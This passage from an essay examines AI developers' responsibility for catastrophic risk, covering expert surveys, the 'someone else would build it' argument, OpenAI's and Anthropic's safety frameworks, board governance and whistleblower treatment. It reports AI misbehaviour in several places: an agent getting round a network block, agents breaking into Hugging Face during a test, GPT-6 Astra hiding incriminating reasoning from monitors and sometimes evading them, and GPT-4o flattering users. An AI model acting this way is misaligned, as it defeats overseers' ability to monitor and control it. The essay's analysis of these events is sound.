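The interviews mostly concerned harms such as bias, surveillance and loss of privacy. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues about much larger harms (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and about 70% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views.

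For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers in 2019. Respondents trusted international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest more than they trusted most technology companies, and a strong majority wanted their own field to review papers for potential harm before publication. For *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

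Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already think the danger is far-fetched have little reason to read about it. Agreeing that researchers should be concerned is a weaker commitment than accepting responsibility for what one's own system does.

### "Someone else would build it anyway"

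A person can believe that a technology is dangerous and still help to build it, on the grounds that refusing would change nothing. None of these studies measured how many practitioners think this way, but Ali and colleagues cite an analysis which found that many published AI ethics principles take it for granted that the technology will be built. The argument has four steps:

1. If this developer does not build the system, someone else will build one that does as much harm.
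2. So the same harm will happen whether or not this developer builds it.
3. Nobody is to blame for building something that makes no difference to the harm.
4. So this developer is not to blame for building it.

Step 2 follows only if the other company builds its system *instead of* this one, and not as well as this one. Suppose that the developer's system would do expected harm *h*, and a rival's would do *g*. Let *q* be the chance that the rival builds if the developer stays out, and *r* the chance that it builds if the developer goes ahead. Total expected harm is then *h* + *rg* if the developer builds and *qg* if it does not, so

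added harm = *h* − (*q* − *r*)*g*

With *h* set at 100, some invented cases give very different answers.

| Situation | *q* | *r* | *g* | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job, with an equally able applicant waiting | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| The rival builds whatever the developer does | 90% | 90% | 100 | 100 |
| The developer's entry spurs the rival on | 50% | 80% | 100 | 130 |
| A less careful rival would take the developer's place | 90% | 0% | 150 | −35 |

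The argument is strongest for an ordinary employee, since only one person can fill a given post. It is much weaker for a frontier developer, because several companies are building similar systems and one company's entry does not make the others leave. If two developers each run an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 9.75%, nearly twice the risk from one. The argument is stronger for harm that can happen only once. If someone has already published instructions for making a weapon, publishing them again adds little. Even then, refusing to be first might delay the harm and give others time to prepare.

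The last row of the table is the argument for building a dangerous technology to keep it out of worse hands. The argument holds only if the developer is actually safer than the rival and displaces it. If five companies each believe that they are the safest, at least four are wrong. Each may be right that a rival would carry on without it, even though all five could stop if they agreed to.

In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on AI for military drones, and Google withdrew from the project. The Pentagon's programme continued with other contractors, including Palantir, so the prediction that someone else would do the work was largely right. It is harder to establish whether the protest delayed the programme or changed what the Pentagon built.

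Step 3 is a moral claim, and some philosophers reject it. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams objected to treating it as obvious that George should accept because he would do less damage, since that ignores how deeply George opposes the work. On this view, people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, even if the outcome would be the same without them.

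### A community that took the risk as its own

Many people in AI safety consider it their responsibility to prevent a catastrophe, even when their daily work is far from causing one. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how they came to share this view in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). The researchers trace the field's epistemic culture, or its way of producing and checking knowledge, partly to effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism gives great weight to people who will live in the distant future.

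Ahmed and colleagues examined online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Students might meet an idea on a forum, choose a career because of it, and then publish research there. Large donations helped the community grow, including money from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried before his exchange went bankrupt in 2022. Its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, and Ahmed and colleagues argue that outsiders need to understand the community's culture to judge its claims.

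Some people who take the risk seriously share part of this criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the field left academia's drawbacks behind by building its own institutions, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. But the community is less uniform than it may look from outside. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts about the future of AI and the field's mistakes, and they disagreed widely.

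A stronger reply is that this community's concern led to work that few others were doing. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system from people's judgements of its behaviour, which helps when nobody can write down exactly what they want. People worried about catastrophic risk also developed many of the early tests for dangerous capabilities and proposed the first safety frameworks. But training on human judgements, though developed as safety research, also made chatbots much more useful and so helped to speed up the AI industry.

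Agreement deserves less weight when people got their belief from the same source, although the source does not settle whether the belief is true. If 20 people adopt a 10% estimate of catastrophe after reading the same essay, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to 20. Experiments that sceptics can repeat are better evidence, regardless of who funded the original experiment.

Ahmed and colleagues begin their paper with an imagined student who learns about AI risk and joins a technology company, where she builds language models and reads safety research in her spare time. She accepts more responsibility than most of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed, but her job is to build the models, and she may have no say in when the company releases them.

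## What precautions have AI companies promised, and have they kept them when it cost them?

Most frontier developers have published rules about when they will hold back a model or guard it more closely. A company can easily keep such a rule while its models are too weak to trigger it, or while the precaution requires little sacrifice. As with the delay at Harrow, the invented company in the first section, outsiders can learn more about a company's attitude from a precaution when they know what the company gave up for it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the longest records, have both made real sacrifices for safety, and both have loosened promises as their models came closer to triggering them.

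### OpenAI's early promises

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit research laboratory. It wrote that its primary duty was to humanity and that it aimed to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Because it feared a race that would leave no time for precautions, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

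OpenAI could lose its whole business by keeping that promise. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and it has never announced that one qualified. A company that considers itself the most careful developer will rarely judge a rival careful enough.

In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. It feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then other researchers had built and released a similar model. The delay cost OpenAI little, because it had no products to sell.

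OpenAI later disowned some of this caution. In March 2025 it wrote that it had approached GPT-2 expecting AGI to arrive in one sudden leap, and so had treated existing systems with "caution disproportionate to their apparent power" (quoted in Zvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*). Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had worked on the GPT-2 release and objected that OpenAI was rewriting history. He said the company had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the new account pushed OpenAI toward releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would put the burden of proof on people who object to a release, as happened to Thiokol's engineers before the *Challenger* launch.

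### The case for releasing in steps

OpenAI's main doctrine since then has been iterative deployment. OpenAI argues that a few hundred testers cannot foresee what millions of people will do with a model. It expected people to use GPT-3, its 2020 model, for political disinformation, but in 2022 it reported that the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It could build defences against these only after seeing them.

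Releasing models in small steps should also keep each failure small. If a company releases a slightly better model every few months, each new fault appears in a system only a little more capable than one the company already understands. A company that worked in secret for five years would face all the faults at once, in a much more powerful system. Gradual release also gives schools, banks and legislators time to adapt, and people get the benefits sooner. In computer security, defenders can use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.

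All this depends on AI progressing gradually. In the 2025 post that Zvi quotes, OpenAI described the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argued that if this is right, a company can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

The method worked roughly as intended in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Real use exposed the fault within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. But some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI treated this warning much as Linden treated its odd test result, and went ahead because its measurements and a trial with users looked good. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would allow such impressions to block a release.

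### "The time for trial and error is over"

On 3 October 2026, *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had helped write its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. Robinson accepts part of the case for iterative deployment. He told WBOI, in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that it "worked well when we were dealing with chatbots". He thinks it fails for agents, because they act in the world and can do much more damage.

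His central claim is that learning from failures "guarantees periodic failures" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). Those failures become larger as models become more capable. He says AI now needs "something much closer to perfection the first time" (Drudge Retort, *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*). He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster.

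A simple model shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that the first release has a chance *p* of a serious failure, which would do damage *d*. After each release, learning multiplies the chance of failure by *l*, which is less than 1, and greater capability multiplies the damage by *g*. Then

expected damage from release *n* = *pd*(*lg*)^(*n*−1)

The expected damage falls over time only if *lg* is less than 1, which means that learning has to reduce the chance of failure faster than capability increases the damage a failure would do. In an invented example, *p* is 20%, each release cuts the chance of failure by a fifth (*l* = 0.8), and each new model can do 1.5 times as much damage as the last (*g* = 1.5). By the tenth release, the chance of failure is down to 2.7%, but a failure would do 38 times as much damage, so the expected damage is about five times what it was at the start.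 The company would see failures becoming rarer and might conclude that its method was working.

Nobody has measured *l* or *g* for AI, so the model cannot show who is right. Better defences could keep *g* low. But the calculation also assumes that the company can learn from every failure, and after an irreversible failure there would be no next release to improve.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could "safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). It also said it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). Some evidence supports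 this reply. After an agent got round a network block in September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). It had also just cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

The reply does not answer Robinson's main point, because a company that pauses after each failure is still learning by trial and error. Releasing models more slowly would not have been enough either, because with agents the dangerous trials begin before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on an unreleased model during a test.

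OpenAI has since moved some way toward Robinson's position. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has begun to write safety cases. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as SUBSAFE does for submarines. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI had seven weeks earlier called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and warned that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

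That difficulty also counts against Robinson's comparison. An AI company could copy the redundancy of nuclear plants and airports now, but not their staff's knowledge of what normal behaviour looks like. Robinson answers that companies should develop the missing science before they build much stronger systems. He is therefore partly proposing that companies wait, and a company that waited alone would have to let its rivals get ahead.

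### A rule with an exception for rivals

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, its written rules on severe dangers, in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

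A model reaches the High level when it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by removing obstacles to large-scale hacking. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing the model. A model reaches the Critical level when it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well, and halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. This is a clear norm of precaution, because OpenAI accepted that it might need to guard against harms that had never happened.

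The 2025 version also added an exception that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

This exception rests on the argument that "someone else would build it anyway", but adds conditions. The conditions matter because a second dangerous model usually adds to the danger from the first. But the exception also lets the least careful developer determine how far others can lower their safeguards. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI's are at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival, and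 any other company with a similar clause could do the same. OpenAI did not invoke the exception when it announced the designation and release of GPT-6 Astra.

In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers, leaving it to the company's other policies. It also gave safety drills lower priority, saying that continuous testing was more durable. High-reliability organisations do both, because drills test whether people know what to do as well as whether the safeguards hold.

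### The first Critical model

GPT-6 Astra was the first expensive test of the rule on Critical models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It restarted that run on 28 August.

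On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Testers had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It began releasing the model two days later, but reserved the most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

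OpenAI reported that these precautions required substantial engineering work and brought "significant costs and delays to frontier research", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The new monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by an estimated 20%. Staff also had to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue.

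OpenAI did not clearly break its rule, but the way it wrote the rule makes a breach hard to identify. Smaller-scale training on Astra continued in August under the new controls. Whether OpenAI should have halted everything depends on when Astra became a Critical model. OpenAI made that classification itself, on the same day it declared the safeguards adequate. The 2025 framework gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, so outsiders had no earlier standard for judging Astra's safeguards.

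OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026. OpenAI mentioned no new version when it designated or released Astra.

The evidence for release was mixed. When testers tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, the predecessor tried in 56% of cases and Astra in none. But OpenAI also reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors,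 it sometimes succeeded. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" lets OpenAI decide how much such a result should count.

OpenAI reportedly broke an earlier promise of computing power. In 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute", as Lawfare recounts, and people familiar with the matter told Fortune that month that OpenAI had never delivered the full amount. OpenAI could release products without Superalignment's research, but it could not release Astra without its monitoring. This may explain why it paid for the monitoring but did not give the team all the computing power it had promised.

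Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, answered critics by saying that they did not know when they would reach their safety bar for future releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". The delays to Astra and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra are consistent with that statement, although OpenAI was by then under intense public scrutiny.

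### Anthropic's reason for building at all

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. They thought AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history but decided to build it anyway. The company published its reasons in 2023. It believed powerful AI was coming whether or not it took part. It argued that some safety research needs the most capable models, because certain problems do not appear in smaller ones. It also argued that a company at the frontier can set standards that rivals and lawmakers copy, and may keep a less careful developer from taking the lead.

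By the calculation in the previous section, Anthropic reduces harm by building AI only if it displaces a more dangerous rival, or if its research and example outweigh the danger it adds. Anthropic does not seem to have displaced a rival, because OpenAI and Google stayed in the market after it entered. It may even have led them to move faster.

The evidence for Anthropic's influence on standards is better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. But nobody can observe what those companies would have done without Anthropic.

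Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the industry. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won most of the public's attention. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

More recently, Anthropic has presented safety as good for business. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that companies want models they can control and understand. The business case is plausible for everyday faults, which quickly cost customers money, just as unplanned shutdowns cost the owners of nuclear plants money. It is less plausible for a rare catastrophe, because most of the victims would not be customers.

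### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. Anthropic modelled it on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) pairs a level of capability with the safeguards that models at that level need. Models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic promised that if the safeguards were not ready in time, it would pause training or delay release until they were.

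The rule first applied on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had ruled out the danger for every earlier model but could not do so for this one, so it activated ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them. Harrow followed the same rule, treating missing evidence as a reason for caution. Anthropic tightened its protection against theft of the model and used separate AI classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

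In Anthropic's earlier research, a version of these classifiers reduced the success rate of attempts to get around a model's restrictions from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic activated the safeguards on the day of release, so the episode did not test whether the company would hold back a finished model.

Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. Eight days before the activation, it revised the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The change may have been reasonable, since determined insiders are very hard to stop. But the timing invites suspicion, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because it had learned something or because it needed to meet it.

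### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the general promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. The company would now consider delaying development if it thought that it led the field by a significant margin and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap setting out its safety goals, and regular Risk Reports assessing the dangers of its models. Anthropic separated the precautions it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

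Anthropic gave several reasons. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. The tests had also proved ambiguous, because a model could come close to a threshold without anyone being able to show whether it had crossed it. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as protection against theft by a powerful state, were probably impossible for any company to achieve without government help. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would turn the early voluntary frameworks into binding rules, but they had not.

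Critics replied that the promise was meant for competitive conditions. A company with no rivals would have little reason to rush and would hardly need such a promise. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, welcomed the greater openness about risk. But he worried, much as Vaughan did in her account of the O-rings, that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

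Anthropic's argument about pausing alone is strong if a pause would only let a less careful company take the lead, but weaker if the pause would persuade others to stop, give a government time to act, or keep Anthropic's own model from causing harm. The new condition also makes a pause unlikely, because at most one company can have a significant lead, and in a close race none does. If five equally advanced companies all followed Anthropic's rule, none would have to pause, however dangerous their models were.

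Anthropic did not immediately become less cautious under the weaker rule. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding flaws in software, and said that its policy had not required this. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down together. But Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi's critical reading of the company's prospectus. It would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but wanted the other steps to apply to everyone.

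Zvi reports that Anthropic also told investors it expected to lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve its own AI. OpenAI took a more cautious public position on the extreme version of this, fully autonomous self-improvement. It wrote in September that "we should not pursue" this until it can be done safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Neither company proposed to stop using AI in its research.

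### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In 2018, after its employees protested against work on military drones, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025, as military demand for AI was growing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the Google executive James Manyika cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

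Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from May 2024. Its "critical capability levels", the equivalent of OpenAI's thresholds, are the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In a 2025 revision, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted these safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In March 2025, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a report on its safety tests. Google called the release experimental and published a first report about three weeks later.

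Meta long favoured publishing its models for anyone to download. It cannot withdraw a published model after finding a fault, so iterative deployment protects Meta less than it protects OpenAI. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and would not release one that brought such an attack substantially closer. If a rival's model already made the attack possible, Meta's might not count as "uniquely" enabling it, even though it could still give more people the means to carry it out.

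The rules of all these companies except xAI therefore depend in some way on what other developers do. Each dependence is defensible by itself, but together they allow precautions to weaken throughout the industry even if every company follows its own policy.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, which now operates as SpaceXAI, has treated its promises more loosely. It published a draft framework in February 2025, said that it would finish it within three months, and did so after six. In July it released Grok 4 without the customary safety report, which followed in August. Its final framework includes an unusually precise limit, under which a model may be released if it lies in fewer than half of the cases in a particular test of honesty. Anyone can check that limit, unlike OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", but it is not demanding. A precise promise is useful for holding a company to account only if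 the number is also strict enough to matter.

### Who can say no to a release?

Each company has people who review the risks of a new model, but in most cases they advise and someone else decides.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who could overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | The board, through its Safety and Security Committee |
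| Anthropic (policy of May 2025) | Internal and outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | Senior executives | Alphabet's board |
| Meta | Internal reviewers | Senior executives | The board, although Mark Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes |

OpenAI's rules are unusually clear about the limits of its Safety Advisory Group's role. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can decide without the group, and does not allow it to "filibuster". The members have more standing than the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, because every covered release goes to them, but they lack the independence of SUBSAFE's technical authority. OpenAI wrote in its November 2026 post that its safety findings "may be reviewed" with the group, but did not say how often.

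The board's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until its concerns were resolved and had already reviewed the safety assessment of the model o1. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human judgements, joined the committee on 9 September 2026. He has warned that AI could cause an irreversible loss of control in the very near future, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. He can now vote on decisions that the advisory group can only influence.

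A board may be unable to use a power it formally holds. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, but it did not accuse him of an unsafe release. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. Directors who stopped a valuable release would need enough support from staff and investors to withstand the reaction.

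### Anthropic's trust after the stock listing

Anthropic tried to protect its mission from investors by creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees with no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, with an expected value of about $1.5 trillion, the trust kept the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it could replace directors, who could then replace him.

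New shareholders have little control over either the trust or the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic gave its seven founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors therefore cannot outvote the founders to reverse a costly delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its decisions might "conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its stated mission and the people its conduct affects alongside its shareholders' interests.

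The arrangement does more to protect the founders' judgement from investors than to protect the public from the founders' mistakes. Zvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them. He also thinks the trustees are better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan works in an industry that must prove its products safe before selling them, but neither man is an AI researcher.

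The founders also have a financial interest in the outcome. Each owns more than 240 million ordinary shares, which a long delay could make less valuable, although they have pledged 80% of their holdings to charity. The company could afford to wait for some time, with about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes, it also owed around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, most of which it could not cancel. If those payments were spread evenly, these reserves alone would cover two to three years of them.

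A shortage of money would therefore not force Anthropic to release a particular model next month, though fear of falling behind might. The trust is poorly placed to intervene that quickly. OpenAI released Astra two days after designating it Critical. If Anthropic moved as quickly, the trustees would have to change the board and the new directors would have to stop the release, all within two days.

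## What happens to AI staff who raise safety concerns?

Employees often see a fault in a new model before directors, regulators or customers do. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when they think an organisation is going wrong. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people put off leaving and try voice first.

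Hirschman got the idea partly from Nigeria's railways, which ran badly despite competition from lorries. He concluded that the railways had lost their most demanding critics because the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries. An AI company can lose its critics in the same way. Suppose 30 of its 100 staff would object to a risky release, and 15 of them resign and are replaced. If 30% of the replacements would also object, the company has about 20 objectors instead of 30.

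Being able to leave can also make speaking up more effective, because managers have more reason to listen to employees who might quit. Employees can do both by resigning and publicly explaining why, though OpenAI's contracts made this very expensive until 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Employees who did not sign within 60 days risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the only events where they could sell their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

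Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to cancel equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel theirs, and released them from their promise not to criticize the company unless it had made the same promise to them. The threat could keep former staff quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, so outsiders who heard no complaints from them could easily have thought former staff had none.

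Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 it told the people who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns, and its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy ruled out clauses that would prevent this. These changes in practice followed press reports and public criticism by former employees.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried the signers involved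 nothing illegal.

The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not forbid or punish criticism about risks.
2. They would let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against staff who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

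The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee decide that the other channels have failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers called OpenAI reckless without giving many details. The confidentiality agreements may explain that, since giving details could have broken the contract the letter objected to. The signers may also have had no hidden disaster to reveal. TheWrap concluded that the people leaving OpenAI at the time were uneasy about the company's processes and feared that it would overlook dangers in the future.

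OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. It offers staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that they may go to government agencies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Staff can cite a written policy, but they will judge it by how the company treats the first colleagues who use it.

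### Do 82% of AI workers stay silent?

In a survey by a company called Movchan Agency, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Several outlets reported in October 2026 that these workers had kept quiet about safety, but the figure would also include someone who doubted a sales claim about a chatbot's accuracy. Asked why they stayed quiet, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

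The headline figure also counts people who stayed silent once the same as people who never speak up. If every worker had faced 50 such moments, with a 29-in-30 chance of speaking up each time, about 82% would still have stayed silent at least once, and half would have done so more than once. In the survey, 54% had stayed silent more than once, so its results are consistent with both a workplace where people nearly always speak up and one where they rarely do.

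The figure cannot support an estimate about frontier developers because the sample size and recruitment method are unknown. A survey that spreads through social media, for example, tends to attract people with complaints. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, has developed a survey of AI insiders with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. Ethics approval protects respondents but does not make them representative. The reasons Movchan's respondents gave are more believable than the percentage, because they match what Widder, Zhen and colleagues heard from software engineers about savings and insecure jobs.

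### Four resignations

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He complained about his team's access to computing power and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". Later that month OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* noted that many of the committee's members were existing OpenAI directors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on it until September, when OpenAI made it independent of management. Several other people had left and criticised the company around the same time as Leike, so this change in practice may not have been a response to him alone.

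Leike moved to Anthropic to head a new team (Improve the News, *Anthropic hires former OpenAI safety lead to head up new team*, 2024). His work continued and a more safety-minded rival gained from it, but OpenAI lost one of its strongest internal critics, much as Nigeria's railways lost their most vocal customers to trucking.

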